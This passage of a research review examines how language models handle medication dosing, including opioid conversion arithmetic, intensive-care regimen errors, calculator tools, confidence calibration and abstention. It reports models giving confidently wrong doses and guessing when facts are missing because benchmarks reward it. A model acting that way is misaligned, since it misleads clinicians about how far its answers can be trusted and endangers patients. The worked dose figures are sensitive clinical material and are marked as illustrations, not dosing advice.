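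English answers scored up to 4.8 percentage points higher than German ones, or about one point on the 21-point scale. Copilot's median was the same in both languages. The gap is small compared with the differences between chatbots, but models have a great deal of German medical text to learn from, and the study can't show how large the gap would be for a language with much less.

The study has two limitations. One pharmacist scored all the answers and could see which chatbot had written each one. The question also left out the patient's weight and the reason for each drug, giving only kidney function, drugs, doses and frequencies. Nobody could confirm a dose of enoxaparin without knowing the patient's weight and why the drug was prescribed. A chatbot ought to have asked for these details, but the researchers wanted one short, uniform question and allowed no follow-up.

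### Converting one opioid into another

Patients who take an opioid, such as morphine, for a long time sometimes have to switch to a different one. The calculation runs through several steps. *Support of opioid rotation using online apps* gives ratios from a German guideline and 16 sample conversions drawn from the work of the pain service at the Charité hospital in Berlin. One of them starts with a patch that releases 75 micrograms of fentanyl an hour and ends with hydromorphone tablets:

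1. Over 24 hours the patch releases 75 × 24 = 1,800 micrograms, or 1.8 mg.
2. The guideline treats 1 mg of fentanyl from a patch as equal to 100 mg of morphine by mouth, which gives 180 mg of morphine.
3. It treats 1 mg of hydromorphone as equal to 7.5 mg of morphine, which gives 180 / 7.5 = 24 mg of hydromorphone a day.

The 24 mg is an estimated equivalent dose, and clinicians commonly start lower. Tolerance to one opioid carries over only partly to another, which is called incomplete cross-tolerance. *Supporting clinical guidelines for opioid conversion to methadone and tapering* explains that the patient may therefore need less of the new drug than the ratio predicts. According to *Beyond the Ladder*, a guide to treating acute pain, clinicians usually cut the calculated dose by about 25% to 50%, which here would leave 12 to 18 mg a day, and then adjust it to the patient's pain and risk.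 The guide advises particular caution with fentanyl patches, including following local protocols and using specialist support where available, so the figures here only illustrate the arithmetic and are not dosing advice.

The size of the error depends on which step goes wrong. Forgetting to multiply by 24 hours gives 1 mg a day, which would leave the patient in severe pain and possibly in withdrawal. Multiplying by 7.5 at the last step instead of dividing gives 1,350 mg, which any maximum-dose rule would stop. Leaving out the reduction gives 24 mg, up to twice the intended dose. This error is the hardest to catch because 24 mg is an ordinary amount for some patients and the arithmetic is correct.

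People find these conversions hard too. *Barriers to Safe Opioid Prescribing in Al-Ahsa Hospitals*, an interview study from Saudi Arabia, quotes a clinical pharmacist who had three doctors work out how much oral morphine should replace a particular patch. No two of them arrived at the same dose. The interviewees used tables from textbooks, phone apps or memory, and knew of no approved table at any of the hospitals. A fair test of a model has to specify the table and accept a range of answers, because clinicians must judge how far to reduce the converted dose.

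### Intensive care regimens

Patients in intensive care may need all of these calculations on the same day. *Large language models management of complex medication regimens* tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 in the autumn of 2023 on seven such cases, with an eighth as a worked example. Seven critical care pharmacists reviewed every regimen without knowing which model had written it. They found a median of 4.1 to 6.9 errors per regimen, depending on the model, and would have kept 54.6% to 67.3% of the drugs.

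The study calculated each model's rate of life-threatening advice as a share of the pharmacists' 49 individual reviews of that model. The pharmacists judged GPT-4's advice life-threatening in eight reviews, the lowest rate of any model. Those eight reviews were spread over three of its seven regimens, so the pharmacists often disagreed about what was life-threatening.

The kinds of error are more useful to know than the error rates. For a patient with dangerously high pressure in the skull, one model recommended 250 mL of very concentrated salt solution, when the usual amount is 30 mL. Models often failed to adjust doses for kidney function, and sometimes suggested giving an oral drug intravenously. GPT-3.5 prescribed the antibiotic vancomycin as a single dose of 1,250 mg in one case and as 1,250 mg every 12 hours in another, and included a target blood level only in the second. Models also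 copied the current rate of a blood pressure infusion into the new plan instead of instructing nurses to adjust the rate to reach a target pressure.

A calculator would not have prevented these errors, because none of them was a mistake in arithmetic. It would have carried out whatever calculation the model entered, and the 250 mL of salt solution required no calculation. A fixed maximum dose would have caught the salt solution error.

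### What a calculator fixes

Language models produce numbers the same way they produce words, so they can write down a correct formula and still get the arithmetic wrong. Letting the model run a calculator or a short program prevents these arithmetic errors. How much this improves the doses depends on how many errors come from arithmetic rather than from choosing the wrong formula or using the wrong values for the patient.

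*Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) came close to measuring these separately. The study used 1,100 patient notes, each calling for one of 55 medical calculations, such as creatinine clearance. The two main models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

| What the model had to do | 7 billion | 32 billion |
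|---|---|---|
| Recall the formula, find the values, write a program | 28.0% | 44.7% |
| Use a supplied formula and values, do the sum itself | 72.0% | 83.5% |
| Use a supplied formula and values, write a program | 75.3% | 90.5% |

Having the larger model run a program instead of doing the arithmetic itself added about 7 points, with an uncertainty range of 0.5 to 14.6. For the smaller model it added 3 points, which could be chance. Giving either model the right formula and values added about 46 points, so a calculator removed only the smaller part of these models' error.

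The researchers changed the formula and the values together, so the table doesn't show how many of the 46 points came from each. In another test, they used a library of 22 calculators written by hand, which covered 440 of the notes. The larger model got 97.5% of those notes right when it only had to find the values and pass them to the library, but 57.6% when it also had to recall the formula and write the program. On these notes the formula was apparently the main problem, although the library also helped by specifying which values to look for. The 22 calculators included no scoring systems, where deciding whether a patient meets a criterion is often harder than finding a number.

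*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) found a similar pattern on the same family of notes. Once a model had the formulas, it made almost no recall errors, but it still made mistakes in finding values and in arithmetic. Training can also help. In *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding*, Ming, Zhang and Wu (2026) taught three small models to write their calculations as programs, and accuracy rose by 20 to 30 points.

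*Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, October 2026) describes a stronger system. For each of the 55 calculations, GPT-5.5 looked up the rules and wrote a reusable calculator, which the researchers tested on eight examples. A small model, Qwen3-8B, then read each patient note and filled in the calculator's fields. The system got 86.7% of the 1,100 answers right, compared with 69.5% for a version of Qwen3-8B trained to answer without a calculator.

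That left 146 wrong answers, and in 80 of them the small model had entered a wrong value. For example, it read that a man with chest pain took atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, but didn't infer that he had high cholesterol, so his heart risk score was one point too low. The model filled in 97.5% of fields correctly, but a single wrong field can make a result wrong.

In the other 66, the values were right but the calculator was wrong or presented the result badly. When asked to convert hydrocortisone to dexamethasone, a steroid dose calculator first searched the drug's name for "cortisone", found it inside "hydrocortisone" and used the ratio for cortisone. The answer was 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg, about a fifth too low. A person who made this mistake might get the next patient right, but the program would repeat it for everyone on hydrocortisone until somebody noticed.

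Writing a calculator from memory was riskier still. When GPT-5.5 wrote calculators without looking up the rules or testing the results, they gave the right answer 74.5% of the time even with perfect values, compared with 94.9% when it did both. This is a good reason to prefer calculators that people have verified in advance, including those in commercial dosing tools, over ones that a model writes on the spot.

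Verified calculators can be incomplete or out of date, however. The German opioid guideline does not cover six of the 16 conversions from the Charité. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues reviewed the 55 calculations in their test and had concerns about the version, use or coefficients of 16. Current guidelines have replaced four of those 16, so a system can score full marks by reproducing an outdated formula.

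All of these tests specify the calculation, but a doctor is more likely to describe a patient and ask what to do. *MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models 118 vaguely worded tasks, along with a hospital database, web search and the ability to run programs. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of them, chose 66.7% of the calculators that the answer key required and retrieved 71.1% of the necessary data, but only 33.9% of its calculated results were correct. The 66.7% may somewhat understate how well it chose, because another model, GPT-5, helped write the key's sequences of calculators, and a doctor might reasonably choose others. Most of the calculations were risk scores rather than doses.

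Models that had a calculator didn't always use it. GPT-5 ran a program about once in every 16 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 about four times per task. Almost all of the models relied on memory instead of looking up a calculator's rules. Zhu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model to use every tool heavily, and it retrieved more of the data than Claude Opus 4.5 did, but only 20.1% of its results were correct. Newer models are much better at using tools, so these scores would probably be higher today. A hospital can also send every dose through the calculator, whether or not the model calls it.

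The dosing rules for paracetamol are short enough to write into a program, and Kousar and colleagues tested one on DoseBench. It searched each question for the drug, the strength and the times, and then applied the label's limits. It could process only 38 of the 230 questions and got 13 of them right, mostly because it couldn't work out the timing from the way people write. A language model could ask for the amount and time of each dose and give them to the program as the separate entries it needs. DoseBench didn't test that arrangement, because each model had to answer from the first message alone.

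## Whether a model's confidence shows when it is wrong

Sending a pharmacist only the low-confidence drafts would help only if a model's confidence dropped when it was wrong. Software could then accept the high-confidence answers and pass the rest to the pharmacist, and a model that gets one dose in ten wrong might still be safe to use.

Researchers measure a model's confidence in three ways. They can ask the model to give its answer along with a number for how confident it is, which is its stated confidence. They can look up the answer probability. A model assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment, so if the answer is a single letter such as B, the answer probability is the one the model gave to B. Or they can ask the same question many times and count how often the same answer comes back.

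### Calibration and discrimination

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, with larger groups counting for more. If group *m* contains *n* of the *N* answers, then

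$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 dosing questions:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 | 56 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The calibration error is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.18. If a hospital sends the 20 less confident answers to a pharmacist, she can catch 10 of the 34 errors, but the other 24 are among the 80 answers that nobody checks.

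If the developers relabel the two groups as 0.7 and 0.5, the calibration error falls to zero, but the same 20 answers go to the pharmacist and the same 24 errors get through. A hospital that sees 0.7 still can't tell which of the unchecked answers are wrong, but it knows that three in ten will be and can decide to check them all.

Finding them requires discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. In the example, the AUROC is 0.57 both before and after the relabelling. A model that gave all 100 answers a confidence of 0.66 would be perfectly calibrated but have no discrimination.

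### Asking the model how sure it is

The newest large test of stated confidence is *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, June 2026). It used 100 questions from each of 20 specialties in MedMCQA, a collection based on Indian medical exams. Six models answered every question and then, when prompted a second time, rated their certainty in each answer from 0 to 100.

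| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

An average gap of six points between confidence and accuracy is respectable, but a model's accuracy was a poor guide to its calibration. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate of the six models but the second worst calibrated. Calibration also varied by subject. Averaged over the models, the error ranged from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, so a model's overall figure may not hold for the drugs a particular clinic uses. Some of this spread is probably chance, because splitting 100 questions into several confidence groups leaves only a few answers in some of them. Newer models have since replaced all six.

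A calibration error of 0.10 doesn't imply confidently wrong recommendations in at least one decision in ten, although Boie and colleagues interpret it that way. A model that reported 90% confidence every time and was always right would also have an error of 0.10.

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring whether a model's confidence differs between right and wrong answers. It tested 12 models that are now outdated, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3-70B, on 655 medical licensing exam questions and two rewordings of each, for a total of 1,965. The models' confidence averaged 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong.

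Omar and colleagues report that GPT-4o had the largest gap between its confidence in right answers and in wrong ones, at 5.4 points, although Llama-3-70B's gap was 5.9 in their results. Neither gap is of much practical use. GPT-4o's confidence typically varied by about 15 points from one answer to the next, so its confidence levels for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. Qwen2-7B was slightly more confident when it was wrong.

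The weaker models tended to be more confident. Qwen2-7B got 46% of the questions right with an average confidence of about 76%, while GPT-4o got 74% right with an average of 63%. Someone who asked several of these models the same question and trusted the most confident one would often have picked a worse model.

One explanation is that a model produces its confidence number largely without using whatever tracks whether the answer is right. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces much of the inflation to a small set of components that push the number up whether or not the answer is right. Adjusting only ten of them greatly improved calibration. But better calibration alone wouldn't help a pharmacist find the errors, as the relabelling example shows.

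### The probability behind the answer

Answer probability distinguishes right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence does, at least on exams. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 2,522 MedQA questions for nine models, all since superseded, ranging from Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini to GPT-4o. Stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.70, and answer probability between 0.71 and 0.87.

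GPT-4o had the highest score on both measures. At the best cut-off for answer probability, 79% of its right answers and 13% of its wrong ones were above the cut-off. Since it got 89% of the questions right, a hospital using that cut-off would defer about 28% of the questions and catch 87% of the errors. With the best cut-off for stated confidence, it would defer about 38% and catch 74%. GPT-4o's stated confidence was therefore of some use, even though the gap between its average confidence on right and wrong answers looked negligible in the study by Omar and colleagues.

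These results somewhat overstate how well the cut-offs work, because Bentegeac and colleagues chose each one using the same questions they tested it on. The best cut-off for GPT-4o's answer probability also rounds to 100%, so telling right answers from wrong ones depended on small differences between probabilities near certainty.

A more serious problem is that many developers don't release answer probabilities. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and Gemini models for this reason, and OpenAI doesn't provide the probabilities for its reasoning models. The method also works best when the whole answer is one letter. An answer such as "50 mg once a day, with a blood count next week" consists of many word fragments, and the model could assign high probabilities to the drug and the unit but a low probability to the digit that sets the dose.

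Decision models are a new type of model designed to choose from a list of options and give a probability for each one. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, tested 13 of them on 1,273 MedQA questions in October 2026, with a cut-off of 0.90 for every model.

JEV, made by the company TypeSafe, gave the best result. Its confidence reached the cut-off on 877 questions, and it got only 15 of those (1.7%) wrong. The remaining 396 questions contained 134 of its 149 errors. Referring those questions, just under a third of the total, to a pharmacist would therefore have caught 90% of the errors.

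The same cut-off worked badly for other models. Solar Decide Flash was wrong on 96 (12.8%) of the 752 questions where its probability reached 0.90. Solar Decide, a related model, gave its most confident answers an average probability of 0.979, almost the same as JEV's 0.982, but got 89% of them right, compared with 98% for JEV. A clinician therefore learns little from a probability of 0.98 if the model hasn't been tested. JEV's probabilities also shifted by about 1.5 points on average when Freyer and colleagues repeated the questions, so an answer near the cut-off could be sent to a pharmacist one day but not the next.

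A hospital could also reduce errors by using a better model instead of deferring questions to a person. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general model with its reasoning set to low, answered 96.9% of the same questions correctly, making about 40 errors with nothing deferred. JEV would let through only 15 errors, but a person would have to answer 396 questions. Ideally, a hospital would combine the more accurate model with a good confidence signal, but the study did not collect confidence from the general models. MedQA is public, and models that saw its questions in training may look more accurate and better at judging their own answers than they would on new patients.

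### When every answer agrees

Agreement between repeated answers needs no access to probabilities and works for any kind of answer that software can compare. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) chose this signal in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* because earlier research had found it better than the other two in medicine. They wrote 100 questions in which a familiar pattern leads to the wrong answer. In one, a patient takes an anticlotting drug, which suggests a bleed in the brain, but the question also states that the patient has no brain. They asked every model each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days between runs.

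The best models were DeepSeek-R1, which scored 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which both scored 50%, and o1, which scored 48%. Five physicians averaged 66%. All four models were overconfident, in that their answers agreed with each other much more often than they were right, and smaller models were worse.

Agreement between a model's runs can be a poor guide to whether its answer is right. Of the 20 questions most physicians missed, DeepSeek-R1 answered nine correctly in at least 11 of its 15 runs and eight correctly in no more than four runs. Its results were more evenly split on only the other three.

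Kim and colleagues designed their questions to mislead models, and the models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to current performance. But agreement between runs is a weak sign of accuracy beyond these models too, because repeating a question only reveals errors that vary from run to run, such as a slip in arithmetic. A model that ignores kidney function would make the same mistake with the 82-year-old woman's enoxaparin on all 15 runs.

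All eight models had the same problem on the painkiller questions in DoseBench, where their consistency exceeded their accuracy by 25 to 40 points. GPT-5.6-terra was 93.6% consistent but only 54.8% accurate. Even if its runs had agreed perfectly on every question it got right, they would still have agreed about 86% of the time on the ones it got wrong.

### Confidence about doses

DoseBench also provides the most direct evidence on whether confidence reveals dosing errors. Kousar and colleagues asked for a confidence from 1 to 10 with every answer. The results, converted to percentages, cover individual answers rather than the most common one:

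| Model | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 87% | 78% | 0.234 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79% | 66% | 0.237 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89% | 85% | 0.292 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 58% | 0.313 |
| Llama-3-8B | 82% | 81% | 0.325 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88% | 86% | 0.332 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 92% | 86% | 0.346 |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 83% | 0.405 |

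The smallest of these calibration errors is nearly twice the largest in the June 2026 exam study. GPT-5.6-terra's confidence averaged about 90% and its accuracy about 55%, so nearly all of its calibration error is overconfidence. Its developers could remove most of that error by relabelling every answer as 55% confident, but identical labels wouldn't help anyone tell wrong doses from right ones.

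GPT-4o-mini rated its confidence 9 out of 10 both when it correctly rejected a single dose of 1,500 mg of paracetamol and when it wrongly approved one of 2,000 mg, so no confidence cut-off could accept the first answer and reject the second.

Kousar and colleagues measured answer probability for the five open models, using a separate prompt that allowed only a letter as the answer. Its calibration error ranged from 0.331 to 0.450 and was higher than that of stated confidence for all five models. On exams, answer probability had usually been better calibrated than stated confidence. It might still be better at separating right answers from wrong ones on dosing questions, but calibration error doesn't measure that.

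Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tested three of the DoseBench models on 500 MedMCQA exam questions, which allows a rough comparison of each model's performance on the two tasks.

| Model | Exam accuracy | Exam confidence | Exam calibration error | Dosing accuracy | Dosing confidence | Dosing calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 90% | 0.193 | 54% | 87% | 0.332 |
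| Llama-3-8B | 75% | 91% | 0.171 | 50% | 81% | 0.325 |
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 99% | 0.489 | 45% | 84% | 0.405 |

GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 16 points lower on the dosing questions than on the exam, but its confidence was only about 3 points lower, so its calibration error was much larger. Llama's calibration error nearly doubled. Mistral's was somewhat smaller, mainly because its confidence was close to 100% on the exam and had more room to drop. The studies used different prompts and confidence scales, and the exam study ran compressed versions of Llama and Mistral. Even so, the comparison is a good reason not to assume that calibration measured on an exam will hold for doses.

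A leading model of late 2026 that reasons at length might be much better than the models in DoseBench at judging whether the doses it gives are correct, but the exam results can't establish that.

### Declining to answer

A model can also defer on its own by answering that it doesn't have enough information, which researchers call abstention. This matters for dosing because many wrong doses start with a missing fact, such as the time of the last tablet or a recent creatinine result.

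To test whether a model's confidence shows when it is wrong, Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the right option in each of their 500 questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose the new option only 19.2% of the time, GPT-4o 38.2% and Llama-3-8B 15.6%. GPT-5's calibration error rose from a low 0.040 on the original questions to 0.600.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. The cases were complete, but the list of answers lacked the right diagnosis. A model that worked out the diagnosis had no true option to choose, because any option saying the information was insufficient would also have been false. The same objection applies to another part of the study, where the researchers added warnings that details might be missing. GPT-5's confidence barely changed, but no details had been removed, so there was little reason for it to change.

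GPT-5's results also show that a model can lose its calibration but keep some discrimination. On the original questions, 17.2% of its answers were wrong, and 3.4% of all its answers were wrong with a confidence above 0.8. On the altered questions, these figures were 80.8% and 18.6%. Rejecting answers with a confidence of 0.8 or below would have removed about 80% of the wrong answers on the original questions and 77% on the altered ones, but the share of all questions with a confident wrong answer still rose more than fivefold. This cut-off would probably have removed many right answers as well, since GPT-5's confidence on the original questions averaged only 0.81.

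In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested models on cases with missing facts, which are closer to what happens in a clinic. They used about 1,000 questions from MedQA and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a company that sells exam preparation. GPT-4.1-mini found the most important clue in each question and rewrote the question without it. The researchers then compared versions with and without the clue, and with and without an option to abstain. The models ranged from a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to GPT-4.1, and none is current.

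Offering the option to abstain made most models less certain and led to some abstentions. Removing the clue had a much smaller effect on their uncertainty. Ideally, removing the clue would have the larger effect, since the missing clue is the reason to abstain and the option only makes it possible. Larger models weren't consistently better, and asking for step-by-step reasoning hardly helped. Qwen models abstained slightly less often with their thinking mode on.

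Human reviewers checked a small sample of answers from the Qwen models and judged that a clinician should abstain on 38 of 49 questions with a missing clue. The models abstained on 5 of those 38 (13%), and unnecessarily on two others. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 27%, but even at 27% the models would still answer most of the questions on which they should abstain.

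Models may guess instead of abstaining partly because guessing often raises their scores on medical tests. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), accuracy on three sets of medical questions was 86% to 91% with full patient information, and still 58% to 69% with limited information and no chance to ask for more. A model that guesses under those limited conditions scores far better than one that abstains, unless the test penalises wrong answers. The score doesn't measure the harm to a patient who receives the wrong dose because of a guess.

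### Asking for what is missing

Abstaining protects the patient but leaves the question unanswered. A good pharmacist would ask when the patient took the last dose and then answer. Recent models do ask such questions when they have an explicit way to. *PSEBench* (2026) tests how models handle reports of patient safety incidents, and 1,362 of its cases lack a necessary fact. The Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 models mostly asked one question per case, which is about right.

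Others often skipped the question, including DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, whose most common failure in the NHS medication reviews was overconfidence. Three models built for medicine almost never asked. Llama-3.1-8B asked four or more questions in most cases but rarely asked for the missing fact, so counting questions is a poor test of whether a model has noticed that a fact is missing.

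In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B choose between making a diagnosis, asking for one more fact and handing the case to a clinician. Each of 50 invented patients was presented four times, with a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the available facts, making 200 cases. The models could not see how much had been held back.

At least two models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 cases. Even when the models had all the facts, Qwen asked for more information in 50% of cases, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT. Whether a patient gets an answer, a question or a referral therefore depends heavily on which model the clinic uses. The study can't show which model chose best, because nobody had decided beforehand on the right action for each case.

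Yang and Wu also tested whether Qwen asked useful questions. In 105 cases, they compared giving it the fact it asked for with giving it a random fact it hadn't seen. Qwen went on to make a diagnosis 67.6% of the time with the requested fact and 57.1% of the time with the random one. Those diagnoses were right 64.8% and 66.7% of the time, respectively. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, and they give no sign that choosing the fact made Qwen's diagnoses more accurate.

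The extra options also lost some correct diagnoses. When Qwen could only decide or abstain, it made 32 wrong diagnoses and 105 right ones. When it could also ask, 14 of the wrong ones became right or went to a clinician, but 43 of the right ones were lost. Most of those 43 presumably meant extra work for clinicians rather than harm to patients, which is acceptable if the errors avoided are serious enough.

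### After the model defers

All of this assumes that the person who receives a deferred case handles it at least as well as she would have without the model. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues that casts doubt on this. Clinicians who were told that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no model, possibly because they took the abstention as a sign that there was nothing to find. If that result holds for prescribing, telling a pharmacist only that the model deferred could make her worse at her job. She also needs to know why it deferred, for instance because the creatinine result is three months old.

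Few researchers have tried deferral on prescriptions. One exception is *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026), whose system combines the prescriptions a model produces under several sets of learned instructions and sends the patient to a specialist when those prescriptions disagree too much. The paper does not claim that this measure of disagreement comes with a statistical guarantee for future patients.

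A convincing test for doses would use real patient records the model has never seen, including some with missing or outdated results. The model would write out the drug, dose and schedule in full, and the researchers would set the confidence cut-off before looking at the answers. They would report how many dangerous doses scored above the cut-off and how many safe ones scored below it, with separate counts for drugs such as enoxaparin, where a confident error can cause a bleed. They would also need pairs of patients like the two women with clots, because a model that ignores kidney function could be equally confident in the same schedule for both. None of the confidence studies here has done this with a leading model of 2026.
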